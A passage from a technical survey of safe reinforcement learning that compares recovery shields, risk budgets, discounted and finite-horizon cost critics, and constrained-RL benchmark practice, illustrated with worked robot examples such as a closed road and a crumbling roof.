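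Suppose the budget is 0.10, the proposed action needs a share of 0.30 and the backup action needs 0.05. The shield then takes the proposed action with probability 0.2 and the backup action with probability 0.8, because 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. (The method also rescales the budget by γ from one step to the next.)

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost is at most

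x + 2Δ/(1−γ),

where x is the starting budget and Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. The proof needs non-negative costs, finitely many states and actions, and a starting budget no lower than the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost. It makes no assumption about what the task policy proposes, so the limit also applies during training. The weak point is Δ, which nobody can observe while the environment is unknown. The paper lists cases in which Δ shrinks to zero, such as Q-learning with a table and enough exploration, but early in training it may be large.

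Raising γ makes the discounted cost a better approximation of a probability, but it also increases the term 2Δ/(1−γ). The next table combines this limit with the conversion above for a one-time failure, a starting budget of 0.01 and a critic error of 0.0001.

| γ | Limit on discounted cost | Limit on failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.014 | none |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 14.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 8.1% |
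| 0.995 | 0.05 | 8.2% |
| 0.999 | 0.21 | 23.2% |

On the closed road, the robot fails even with a perfect critic. At γ = 0.95, rolling on has the lower discounted cost, so it is the backup action. With a budget of 0.05, the guarantee holds even though the robot goes over the edge on every run.

### A region the system rarely leaves

In *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023) use a discounted cost to define a region of states, then limit the probability of leaving that region at each step.

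Let V(s) be the backup policy's discounted cost from state s. If every unsafe state costs at least ĉ as soon as the system enters it, then V is at least ĉ there too. All states with V at or below some level L, with L below ĉ, are therefore safe. Now suppose that from every state s in this region, the next state s′ satisfies

(1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))] ≤ M, with M below L.

For small β the left side is close to the average of V(s′), and for large β it approaches the worst case. Lederer and colleagues prove that the chance of leaving the region on any one step is then at most

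δ = exp(−β(L − M)).

They also prove that a policy trained in the ordinary way, to minimise discounted cost, satisfies this condition for some β and M. Their assumptions are as follows:

- The engineer knows a probability distribution over the possible dynamics of the system.
- Some policy keeps V(s) at or below θ₁c(s) + θ₂ in every state, with θ₁ below 1/(1−γ). Paying the current cost c(s) forever would give c(s)/(1−γ), so this roughly means that some policy can bring the cost down over time.
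- The cost ĉ of an unsafe state is high enough to stand out from the leftover cost θ₂.

The condition must hold everywhere in the region, so it is stricter than a threshold on a single value. The policy of rolling on fails the condition for every γ. Each step along the closed road multiplies V by 1/γ, so wherever the engineer draws the region's boundary, the last cell inside it leads to a cell outside.

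Swerving at the entrance passes at γ = 0.99, but the guarantee is weak. The region has to exclude the road beyond the entrance, where V starts at 0.547, so L can be at most about 0.54. The best choice of β then gives δ = 0.39, although the true risk of tipping over is 0.05. At γ = 0.95 no L works, because V is lower at the first cell beyond the entrance (0.046) than at the entrance (0.0475). Any region that includes the entrance therefore also includes a cell from which the fall is unavoidable.

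The limit δ applies to each step separately. Over K steps, the guaranteed probability of staying in the region is (1−δ)ᴷ. With δ = 0.0001, this probability is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000.

### What a finite look-ahead leaves out

A look-ahead check over H steps avoids the distortion of discounting, but it gives no guarantee for step H or later. Repeating the check at every step may not help. Suppose a robot patrols under a crumbling roof, where falling stone destroys it with probability 0.0001 on each step. The backup policy keeps the robot under the same roof, so the risk is the same under either policy.

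Over the next 100 steps, the probability of destruction is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 0.995%. The discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is 0.0001/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9999), or 0.99%. A shield with a threshold of 1% allows the patrol under either measure. Both values stay the same for as long as the robot survives, so the shield allows the patrol at every step.

| Steps under the roof | Probability that the robot is destroyed |
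|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

Each check is correct about the 100 steps it covers, but the robot is still certain to be destroyed eventually. A proof can rule this out only if it connects the next H steps to all later steps.

### Assuming that danger shows in time

Goodall and Belardinelli assume that there is a horizon H* such that, if the probability of failing within H* steps of an action is below the threshold, the probability of ever failing after that action is also below the threshold. Checking an action over H* steps is then enough to show that it meets the threshold over an unlimited horizon.

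The crumbling roof example violates this assumption when H* = 100 and the threshold is 1%, because the eventual risk is 100% but the 100-step risk is 0.995%. At H* = 101, the risk within the horizon is 1.005%, so the assumption holds and the shield rejects the patrol. If stones fell a tenth as often, H* would have to be at least 1,006. In a problem with finitely many states and backup policies, a large enough H* always exists, except in borderline cases where the risk approaches the threshold without reaching it. However, an engineer has no way of knowing how large H* must be.

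Goodall and Belardinelli suggest increasing H* until the system reaches the desired safety probability. But test runs of 100 steps under the roof would succeed 99% of the time, so this works only if the tests last much longer than the horizon. They also suggest setting H* to the length of the longest route to failure in the automaton that tracks the safety rule. For a rule like "never get hit", that length is one step, over which the risk is only 0.01%.

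Thomas and colleagues make a related assumption for systems without randomness. From an irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions must lead to a violation within H* steps. They use H* to set the size of a penalty for a policy that also earns reward. After a violation, the agent pays C on every step forever. An unsafe action can at best earn the maximum reward r_max for H* steps before the penalty starts. A safe action can at worst earn the minimum reward r_min forever. The safe action therefore has the higher discounted return whenever

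C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^(H*) − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if H* is 10 and 1.73 if H* is 100. At γ = 0.95 and H* = 100, it must exceed 168. The required penalty grows exactly as fast as discounting shrinks it, so a discounted objective can rule out unsafe actions. The argument assumes there is no randomness. If the safe action could also fail with some small probability, its return could fall below r_min/(1−γ) and the comparison would no longer hold.

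### A recovery shield, step by step

The shield in *RECREG* separates the question of how to recover from the question of when to intervene.

1. The backup policy learns with eventual discounting, so it minimises the probability of ever failing and has no horizon.
2. A separate set of tables estimates how likely the backup policy is to fail within H* steps of a proposed action.
3. The shield approves the task policy's action at step t if this estimate is at most a threshold εₜ. Otherwise the backup policy acts.
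4. The thresholds ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on add up to at most ε, the total risk that the engineer accepts.

The tables in step 2 resemble the finite-horizon tables with one table per depth. With h steps left, the update aims for

Qₕ(s, a) = E[max{c, Qₕ₋₁(s′, b(s′))}], with Q₀ = 0,

where b(s′) is the backup policy's action in the next state. Taking the maximum in place of a sum counts a failed run once, so the result is a probability. Using b(s′) instead of the lowest entry also matters. The lowest entries describe the best possible 100-step plan, but the policy that takes over is the backup policy, which may act differently.

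The same experience can update both sets of estimates, and the shield allows more actions as the backup policy improves. If the backup policy becomes as safe as possible and H* is long enough, the shield allows every action after which some policy could be safe enough.

The check and the backup policy both have to be right. Approximate model-based shielding, an earlier method of Goodall and Belardinelli, checks a fixed number of steps in a learned model, but its backup policy minimises a discounted cost. The next table applies such combinations of check and backup policy to the closed road, when the task policy proposes to roll on at the entrance.

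| What the backup policy minimises | Check covers 50 steps | Check covers 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost, γ = 0.95 | Shield approves, and the robot falls | Shield rejects, but the backup policy also rolls on, and the robot falls |
| Discounted cost, γ = 0.99 | Shield approves, and the robot falls | Shield rejects, and the backup policy swerves with a 5% risk |
| Probability of ever failing | Shield approves, and the robot falls | Shield rejects, and the backup policy swerves with a 5% risk |

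The thresholds can become very small. Dividing ε = 0.01 equally over a mission of 1,000 steps gives a threshold of 0.00001 per step. For a mission without end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest εₜ = 6ε/((t+1)²π²), which starts at 0.006 and falls to 0.0000006 by the hundredth step, so from then on the task policy may take only actions with almost no risk.

Checking such small risks takes a great deal of data. If the shield estimates the risk by simulation, the proof requires (2/e²) log(2/α) simulated paths per check, where e is the allowed error, which must not exceed the threshold, and α is the chance that the estimate is off by more than e. With e = 0.00001 and α = 0.01, that is more than 100 billion paths for one action. Exact calculation avoids the simulation, but a learned model must still be accurate enough. The required number of visits to each state and action grows with (H*/e)², which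 is 10¹⁴ for H* = 100 and the same e. These are worst-case figures, and a simple system may need far less data, but no experiment of ordinary size meets the theorem's conditions at this threshold.

### A gap in the risk budget

The main safety theorem in *RECREG* requires that the backup policy alone fail with probability below ε from every starting state, and that the thresholds add up to at most ε. According to the theorem, the shielded system then fails with probability at most ε, but these conditions guarantee only a bound of 2ε.

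The proof considers the last step t on which the shield approved the task policy's action. Because that action passed the check, the risk from then on is below εₜ. For the steps before t, the proof adds up their thresholds. But the shield may have rejected the task policy's action on some of those steps and let the backup policy act. The backup policy's action didn't have to pass any check, so the threshold for that step doesn't limit its risk.

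Take ε = 1%, with thresholds of 0.4% at step 0, 0.6% at step 1 and zero afterwards. In the starting state every action is risky, and the safest one, which the backup policy takes, fails at once with probability 0.99%. If it succeeds, the robot is in a place where the backup policy could keep it safe forever. Both conditions hold. At step 0 the shield rejects whatever the task policy proposes, and the backup policy acts. At step 1 the task policy proposes an action with a 0.5% risk, which the shield approves. The total probability of failure is

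0.0099 + 0.9901 × 0.005 = 0.01485,

or almost 1.5%. On a 1,000-step mission with equal thresholds, the same start followed by 999 approved actions, each just under its threshold, gives about 1.97%.

To see that the total stays below 2ε, let B be the probability of failure if the backup policy took over now and kept control. While the backup policy acts, B may rise or fall by chance, but its average stays the same because B already accounts for those outcomes. After an approved action at step t, the average of B is at most εₜ, so the action raises the average by at most εₜ. B starts below ε and these increases add up to at most ε, so its average stays below 2ε. B is 1 on every run that has failed, so the probability of failure is at most the average of B, which is below 2ε.

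To fix this, the engineer can let the thresholds add up to ε minus the backup policy's starting risk, if that risk is known. Otherwise, the engineer can require a starting risk below ε/2 and let the thresholds add up to ε/2.

### Dividing the budget between outcomes

Goodall and Belardinelli find equal thresholds too cautious in practice and describe a running budget instead. Subtracting the full future risk of each approved action from the budget would count the same danger several times, since a hazard ten steps ahead appears in ten successive checks. They therefore subtract only the risk of failing on the current step, then adjust the remaining budget to account for the system having survived.

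This rule can overspend when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose the remaining budget is 1% and an action leads with equal probability to a bad place, where the backup policy fails with probability 1.99%, or to a good place, where it never fails. The average risk is 0.995%, so the shield approves. Nothing can go wrong on the step itself, so the budget is still 1% afterwards. In the good place the shield can then approve another action with a risk of 0.999%. The total is

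0.5 × 0.0199 + 0.5 × 0.00999 = 0.0149,

which is again almost 1.5%. The shield has spent the budget on the bad outcome and then spent it again on the good one.

The budget has to depend on which state the system reaches next. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set the budget for each possible next state to the lowest cost achievable from that state, plus the same surplus for every state. Without discounting, the bad state in this example would get a budget of 1.995% and the good state 0.005%, which average to exactly 1%.

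Probabilistic shielding, a 2025 method that Goodall and Belardinelli compare with their own, also divides the risk among the possible next states. It limits the undiscounted probability of ever failing, and the best policy it allows is the best of all policies within that limit. The agent has to choose a risk budget for every possible next state along with its action, which makes learning harder. The engineer also has to know in advance the probabilities that govern safety, as with the version of the recovery shield that provides its guarantee from the first training step.

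### Returning to an invariant set

An engineer can avoid assuming an H* by using a stricter look-ahead check. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) requires the backup policy to return the system to an invariant set within N steps, without a violation on the way. The backup policy can keep the system safe forever inside that set, so the check also covers all later steps.

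A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. Goodall and Belardinelli train one on the system's observed movements and use it to calculate how far the path under the backup policy could stray. The shield calculates this spread directly instead of simulating many paths, so very small thresholds require no extra computation. The shield approves the task policy's action if the system would return in time with probability at least 1−εₜ.

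The theorem guarantees a failure probability of at most ε under three conditions. The backup policy must never leave the invariant set once inside, the system must start inside the set, and the thresholds must add up to ε over the mission. Starting inside the set also removes the gap in the risk budget, because the backup policy's starting risk is then zero.

The proof holds for any choice of N, but a smaller N can make the shield more restrictive. In the braking example, let the invariant set contain all states in which the car has stopped short of the obstacle. At distance 12 and speed 3, braking, coasting and accelerating lead to a stop after 3, 4 and 5 steps, respectively. With N = 3 the shield approves only braking, with N = 4 it also approves coasting, and with N = 5 it approves all three. A plain look-ahead, by contrast, can approve unsafe actions. At distance 4 and speed 3, a one-step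 check approves coasting even though this makes a crash unavoidable, because the crash happens one step later.

As Goodall and Belardinelli write the definition, the visit to the invariant set may also happen at time 0, before the proposed action. A system already inside the set would then pass as long as nothing went wrong for N steps, and the guarantee would depend on N after all. The paper's explanation makes clear that the system has to return after the action, and an implementation should check that it does.

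There is no invariant set under the crumbling roof, because no policy can keep the robot safe there forever. An engineer who tries to apply the method discovers this before the robot starts work, whereas the patrol passes the 100-step check.

Finding the set is the difficult part. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the engineer already has a simple linear controller and an invariant set for it, even though the rest of the dynamics are unknown. In the experiments, software computes the set around a point where the system can rest, by repeatedly overestimating which states the system could reach under the controller. The condition also requires the controller to keep the system inside the set for every possible sequence of disturbances and sensor errors. The disturbances have a known maximum, but the sensor errors are normally distributed, so they can be arbitrarily large. A linear controller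 reacts in proportion to what it measures, so a large enough error would generally push the system out of the set. In practice the engineer has to assume a maximum error and add the probability of exceeding it to the total risk.

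## Benchmark practice: cost budgets per episode and discounted cost estimates

Much research on safe reinforcement learning trains a single policy on a CMDP, with a budget for its average cost and no backup policy. Researchers usually report the undiscounted total cost of an episode, but the policy usually learns from a discounted critic's cost estimates.

### How benchmarks state the budget

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a suite of 18 simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs. In a typical task, a robot drives to a goal and incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone. The paper's definition of a constraint allows a discounted sum of costs, a finite undiscounted sum or a long-run average, and the researcher sets the limit by hand. Results are reported using the undiscounted sum. The learning curves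 on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* web page show the average sum of costs per episode.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor benchmark, uses both conventions. It defines the constraint as an infinite discounted sum with γ below 1, but its results tables compare the cost of an episode with a limit of 25. The software library *OmniSafe* (2023) also marks a target of 25 on its training curves. *SGPC* (2026) still uses 25 as the default limit on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with further tests at 15 and 5.

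A cost limit is hard to interpret without its unit. *Safe CoR* (2024) sets a threshold of 0.025 for a Safety Gym task. As an average cost per step, that equals a total of 25 over a 1,000-step episode. As a limit on the discounted sum at γ = 0.99, it would allow a total of only about 0.25 over the same episode if the costs were evenly spread.

The reported total also does not show how the costs arise. Some algorithms in *OmniSafe* stop an episode when its cost passes the limit, so their reported cost is exactly 25.00 whether or not the policy has learned to avoid unsafe states. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) argues that a limit on total cost does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones, and proposes measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. A robot that enters 25 separate hazards for one step each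 has the same total cost as a robot that stays in one hazard for 25 steps, but their longest runs are 1 and 25.

### What a budget of 25 becomes after discounting

Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a total cost of 25. Its discounted cost depends on when the costs fall.

| Timing of the costs | Episode total | Discounted cost from the start, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 1,000 steps | 25 | 2.5 |
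| Evenly over the first 100 steps | 25 | 15.8 |
| Evenly over the last 100 steps | 25 | 0.002 |

In the first row, each step has a cost of 0.025 and the discount weights add up to almost exactly 100. In the second row, each of the first 100 steps has a cost of 0.25 and the discount weights for those steps add up to 63.4. The third row is the second multiplied by 0.99⁹⁰⁰ (about 0.00012).

If an engineer compares the discounted cost with 25, the constraint is far too loose. A policy can avoid violations for 138 steps and then violate the rule on each of the remaining 862, at a cost of 1 per step, and its discounted cost will still be just under 25.

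Lowering the limit to 2.5 corrects the mismatch only when costs are spread evenly over the episode. A policy that incurs its total cost of 25 in the first 100 steps exceeds this limit despite staying within the episode budget, while a policy that incurs no cost for the first 367 steps and violates the rule on the remaining 633 meets it.

No other limit on discounted cost makes the two constraints equivalent either. If a step can cost at most 1, the discounted cost of a total of 25 ranges from about 0.0012, when it falls on the last 25 steps, to 22.2, when it falls on the first 25. The limit must therefore be at least 22.2 to accept every policy within the budget, but it can't be much above 0.0012 if it is to reject every policy over the budget.

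A budget of zero is an exception because, when costs can't be negative, the discounted sum is zero exactly when the plain sum is zero, so the same policies satisfy both constraints. The two sums can still rank policies differently if none of the policies reaches zero, as on the closed road, where both swerving and rolling on carry some cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the threshold to 0 for all the methods it compares, because it aims for policies that almost never incur a cost.

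### Two uses of cost in training

Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one by charging for cost. The policy maximises

reward − λ × (cost − d),

where d is the limit and the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm also adjusts the price after each batch of experience:

λ ← max{0, λ + η (cost − d)}.

The Lagrange multiplier λ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. An implementation can update λ using the undiscounted total cost of each episode while using a discounted cost critic to decide which actions to discourage.

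The update in e-COP, the finite-episode method from Agnihotri and colleagues, compares the undiscounted episode cost with the limit. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, use no multiplier and compare discounted estimates with a limit they define for an undiscounted sum. Classifying any other implementation requires checking whether its code passes the logged episode cost or a critic's estimate to the update.

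The advantage of updating λ from the total episode cost is that, if training converges with a positive λ, the average episode cost must equal the limit, whatever discount the critic uses. But training may not converge. Suppose the closed road ends in a drop at step 600 of a 1,000-step episode, swerving still has a 5% risk of a crash, and the limit is 0.1 crashes per episode. Rolling on earns more reward, so the robot does that and crashes every time. Its episode cost of 1 exceeds the limit, so λ rises. At γ = 0.99, however, the critic assigns a cost of 0.0024 to rolling on and 0.05 to swerving, so each increase in λ pushes the policy harder towards rolling on.

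Even if swerving carried no risk, the discounted critic would badly distort λ. If swerving gives up one unit of reward, a λ just above 1 is enough to make the policy swerve with an undiscounted critic, but λ has to exceed 416 with the discounted one. At that value, the policy would also give up more than four units of reward to avoid a 1% risk of an immediate crash.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, limits how far each update can move the policy. As Ray and colleagues describe it, CPO calculates a new penalty coefficient at each update instead of adjusting a multiplier gradually. Its theory is for infinite discounted sums. Ray and colleagues were surprised that CPO performed poorly on Safety Gym compared with Lagrangian methods. In the results of Ji and colleagues, CPO finished above the cost limit on 12 of 20 navigation tasks, compared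 with 6 for a Lagrangian version of PPO.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of discounting, because the algorithms differ in many other ways. Implementation details also matter a great deal. On a task in which a simulated car has to press buttons, Ji and colleagues measured costs of 1.75 times the limit for their own version of CPO, and 3.65 and 3.30 times the limit for two others. For FOCOPS, costs were 1.21 times the limit with their version and 6.02 times with the original.

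### A formula for finite episodes

CPO and related methods have to predict how a change to the policy will affect total cost. For this they use the advantage A(s, a), which is the expected cost of taking action a in state s minus the expected cost of letting the current policy choose. Agnihotri and colleagues derive a version for episodes of H steps. If π′ is the old policy and π the new one, then

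J(π) − J(π′) = E[A₁(s₁, a₁)] + E[A₂(s₂, a₂)] + … + E[A_H(s_H, a_H)],

where J is the undiscounted episode total, the states and actions come from π, and A_h is the advantage under π′ at step h. Steps start at 1 here.

To see why this holds, suppose the agent follows the new policy for the first few steps and the old one afterwards. Extending the new policy by one step changes the expected total by the average advantage at that step. After H extensions, the agent follows the new policy throughout, and adding up the changes gives the formula. Every step has weight 1, whereas the discounted version gives step t weight γᵗ, counting from t = 0.

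The cost advantage of an action also depends on the time left. On the original closed road, if the old policy always swerves, rolling on has a cost advantage of 0.95 with 100 steps left and −0.05 with 50 steps left, where a negative value is an improvement. e-COP therefore allows a different policy at each step. It also adds a quadratic damping term that starts to penalise cost before the policy reaches the limit, which is meant to prevent abrupt changes near it.

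Agnihotri and colleagues tested e-COP on eight tasks, with five runs per task and 500 episodes of 200 steps in each run. Its average cost was within the limit on every task. Among the methods that stayed within the limit, it had the highest average reward on five tasks, while FOCOPS, P3O and Lagrangian PPO each beat it on one. CPO had a higher average reward than e-COP on three tasks but exceeded the limit on all three, with a cost of 35.1 against a limit of 25 in the worst case.

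IPO, one of the discounted baselines (γ = 0.99), also kept its average cost at or below every limit, which weakens the case that the finite-episode formula is necessary. It earned less reward than e-COP on all eight tasks, but the damping term may account for part of that gap, and the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the change of objective. The episodes are also short enough to keep the distortion from discounting moderate. If costs are spread evenly, discounting at 0.99 keeps 43% of the total over 200 steps and 10% over 1,000.

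### Average cost per step

For tasks with no natural end, using the long-run average cost per step is another way to avoid discounting. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, note that most benchmarks evaluate policies without discounting, although the algorithms train with it. Raising γ doesn't extend the existing guarantees to the average-cost setting. The theory behind CPO limits each update by subtracting a penalty for changing the policy. Rescaled to an average per step, the penalty's coefficient is proportional to 4γ/(1−γ), which is 396 at γ = 0.99 and 3,996 at γ = 0.999, so the guaranteed improvement falls to minus infinity as γ approaches 1.

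Zhang and Ross replace this coefficient with one based on Kemeny's constant, the average number of steps a policy takes to reach a state drawn at random from its own long-run behaviour. The constant stays finite when every policy keeps revisiting all the states. Their algorithm, an average-reward version of the policy-optimisation method TRPO, clearly outperformed the discounted original on the hardest simulated-robot tasks. Agnihotri and colleagues describe a later algorithm, ACPO, which extends CPO to average costs.

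If identical 1,000-step episodes repeat forever, all three timings in the table have the same average cost, 0.025 per step. An average therefore suits recurring costs, such as time spent in hazard zones, but not a failure that happens only once. A robot that goes over the edge and stays there incurs a total cost of 1 over infinitely many steps, so its average cost is zero. If someone returns the robot to the start after each fall, the average becomes useful again because it measures falls per step.

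### Adding past cost to future cost

Satija and colleagues turn the budget for a whole episode into a check in every state. To the usual value function for future cost they add a backward value function, which estimates the cost that the agent has paid on its way to the current state. A policy passes the check in a state if

past cost + future cost − current cost ≤ d.

The current cost is subtracted because both estimates include it. The agent can learn the backward estimate by bootstrapping from the previous state instead of the next one.

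The backward estimate averages the cost so far over all the runs that reach a state. If half of the runs reach a doorway with no cost and the other half with a cost of 20, the estimate at the doorway is 10 for both. The method can therefore limit the average cost, but it can't make an agent more careful when a particular run has already used up its budget.

Satija and colleagues prove that a policy within the budget stays within it if each update is small enough. The permitted change in the action probabilities in any state is

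(d − current expected cost) / (2 × largest cost per step × T²).

With a limit of 20, an expected cost of 10, a largest cost of 10 and T = 200, this is 0.0000125, so a learner that satisfied the condition would improve extremely slowly. The checks are also generally stricter than the original budget, so the method may not find the best policy within that budget.

In the grid experiment, an agent crossed a 12 × 12 map with pits that cost 10 each. The cost limit was 20, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. Over 20 runs, the new method kept to the limit better than an earlier method based on Lyapunov functions, but earned somewhat less reward. It also kept to the limit better overall on three simulated-robot tasks. When combined with PPO, it failed on one of these tasks because some runs entered unsafe states and never recovered.

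These experiments don't test the undiscounted theory directly, because Satija and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for the value functions to match the methods they compared against. If costs are evenly spread over 200 steps, the discounted past and future estimates at the midpoint, where the check is strictest, add up to only 63% of the true total. Under a limit of 20, a true total of almost 32 could therefore pass. The error is much smaller for an agent that crosses the grid quickly, since even a cost 20 steps away keeps 82% of its weight.

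### Shortening the horizon after a violation

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do without a cumulative budget. Each action has a continuation probability α between 0 and 1, which is lower if the action violates a constraint. The algorithm multiplies the reward for that step by α and replaces the discount factor γ with γα. A violation therefore reduces the value of all the reward that follows. In their Safety Gymnasium experiments,

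α = exp(−k × cost),

where the scale k determines how severe the reduction is.

With k = 0.1, a violation with a cost of 1 gives α = 0.905. If the agent would otherwise earn 1 on every step forever, its discounted return at γ = 0.99 is 100, and an immediate violation reduces it by 9.5. Measured from the start of the run, the same violation reduces the return by 5.2 if it happens at step 60 and by 0.001 if it happens at step 900. This method therefore still gives less weight to late violations.

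The amount an agent loses by violating a constraint also depends on the reward it has left to earn. If it earns 0.1 per step instead of 1, it loses 0.95 instead of 9.5, and if it has no future reward, it loses nothing. The method assumes that rewards are never negative, since otherwise the agent could gain by violating a constraint to shrink its future negative rewards.

This form of α does allow a bound on the probability of a high total cost. Suppose exp(−0.1 × total cost) averages 0.95 over all runs of fixed length. Every run with a total cost of 25 or more has a value of at most 0.082, which is at least 0.918 below 1. The average is 0.05 below 1, so at most 0.05/0.918, or 5.4%, of runs can reach a total of 25. Milosevic and colleagues derive a finite-horizon bound for exponential continuation, but their algorithm maximises reward and doesn't hold this average at a chosen level.

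The experiments covered two versions on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. Both versions had violation levels similar to or lower than those of CPO and a related method, with much higher reward and faster early learning. Neither met the limit on CarButton or PointGoal. The scale k must be tuned for each environment, so an engineer who has to guarantee a cost of 25 still has to find the right setting by trial and error. The comparison also favours the new methods because they reuse old experience and the two constrained baselines don't.

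### When a discounted critic is good enough

The practical case for discounted critics is strong. Zhang and Ross note that leading algorithms typically break down when γ gets too close to 1. In the PPO experiments by Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, a discounted critic gave the best undiscounted return. In the method of Milosevic and colleagues, the combined factor γα never exceeds γ, so the update stays a contraction, which helps the critic learn from old data.

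The figure of 0.002 for late costs also exaggerates how much discounting shrinks them in training, because it is measured from the start of the episode. Most actor-critic implementations drop the outer weight γᵗ, so a robot learns about nearby hazards equally well at step 900 and at step 0. In both cases, a hazard ten steps ahead has 90% of its full weight.

Researchers can also tune the limit, the discount factor or the multiplier until the reported episode cost is acceptable. For example, Agnihotri and colleagues chose the best discount factor for each of their baselines. The tuned setting is reliable only while the timing of the costs stays roughly the same. A discounted limit of 2.5 tuned on evenly spread hazards permits an episode cost of only about 4 if the hazards are all moved close to the start, and it hardly restricts the policy if they are all moved near the end.

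Tuning can't fix a critic that ranks two actions in the wrong order. Such misranking happens when a decision and its cost are far apart, as on the 600-step road. In the standard hazard tasks, the robot incurs a cost as soon as it enters a zone, so a critic with an effective horizon of about 100 steps can usually link the cost to the decision that caused it. Good results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle delayed harm.

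## Controlled experiments on horizons, time limits and discount factors

The methods in a typical benchmark comparison differ in their update rules, networks and tuning as well as their objectives. To measure the objective's effect, an experiment has to change only the horizon, the discount factor or the treatment of time-outs. The best-controlled experiments of this kind use rewards instead of safety costs, but they show how a policy behaves when its training period runs out.

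### Agents that know how much time is left

The simplest example from Pardo and colleagues, the Last Moment problem, has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every step there costs it 1. Episodes last T steps, so the best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump, for a total of 1. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't follow this plan. According to Pardo and colleagues, the best it can do is stay in A and earn 0. (This is true for T of 3 or more. With T = 2, jumping with probability 1/2 earns 0.25 on average.)

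The plan is good only because the episode stops. If the agent had to spend another 100 steps in B, the same jump would earn −99.

Their second example is a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move costs 1, standing still is free, and an episode ends after three steps or at a goal. Pardo and colleagues trained three versions of tabular Q-learning with γ = 0.99, random exploration and random starting cells. The versions differed only in how they handled time:

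- With a separate table for each time step, the agent goes to the closest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays where it is.
- With one table and time-outs treated as real endings, it always heads for the closest goal, even when it can't arrive in time.
- With one table and bootstrapping through time-outs, it heads for the goal worth 50, which is right if the task has no time limit.

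The second version errs because value leaks between cells, as it did on the closed road. The cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49. Under Pardo and colleagues' formula, each cell farther away has 0.66 times the value of the one before it, minus 1, so the next three values are 31.3, 19.7 and 12.0. The last of these cells is four moves from the goal, so a three-step episode starting there can't reach it. Monte Carlo learners don't have this leak because they use each episode's complete return.

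In a third example, which includes a risk of collision, a car is stuck in a queue nine places from its exit. Waiting is safe and moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. With plenty of time, waiting almost always succeeds. With exactly nine steps left, waiting every time succeeds with probability 0.2% and overtaking every time with probability 13%, so overtaking gives the higher expected reward, although the car then collides 61% of the time. An agent trained with PPO learned to adjust its overtaking to the time left when it received that time as an input. Without it, the agent learned a fixed choice for each position, which varied between training runs.

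Pardo and colleagues compared PPO with and without the time input, changing nothing else, on 19 simulated control tasks with ten runs each. At γ = 0.99, the standard version often performed as well at first but then stopped improving. They attribute this to more frequent contradictory targets, because an agent that falls less often reaches the time limit more often. At γ = 1, the standard version often diverged, and the time input made a larger difference. Some of the instability that researchers associate with γ = 1 may therefore come from mishandled time limits.

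### What happens after the last step

In the diving hopper experiment, episodes lasted 300 steps and the robot earned reward for moving forward and staying upright. The dive gained distance, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. Without the time input and with γ = 1, the agent learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

Pardo and colleagues also trained agents to keep moving indefinitely. They changed PPO only by bootstrapping from the last state when the time limit ended an episode. They trained on 300-step episodes (the paper's introduction says 200) and tested for up to a million steps. This version clearly outperformed standard PPO on both the hopper and a two-legged walker, and the hopper kept moving for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The million-step test is better evidence of stability than the published learning curves,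 because those show the discounted return, and at γ = 0.99 rewards after step 300 carry only about 5% of the total weight.

Mishandling time-outs can also make a large buffer of past experience harmful. In a gridworld with a limit of 200 steps and 30 runs per setting, Q-learning got much worse as its buffer grew. Bootstrapping through time-outs removed almost all of this effect. Safety critics often learn from large buffers, so they could have the same problem.

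A backup policy trained over a fixed period has no incentive to leave the system recoverable at the end. Unlike the hopper, it gains nothing from a dive, so it wouldn't learn to dive deliberately. But if its training objective stops at step 300, ending upright and ending halfway through a fall score the same. If avoiding the fall carries even a small risk before step 300, the objective favors falling. A task policy that takes over at step 300, with the robot already falling, can't save it.

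Bootstrapping through time-outs removes this incentive but brings back the discount. An engineer can also keep the fixed period and require the backup policy to end in an invariant set.

### The discount factor in Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each, and on a surgical robot, with three runs. The robot had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, using only camera images. They scored each method by dividing its successes plus 1 by its violations plus 1. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot.

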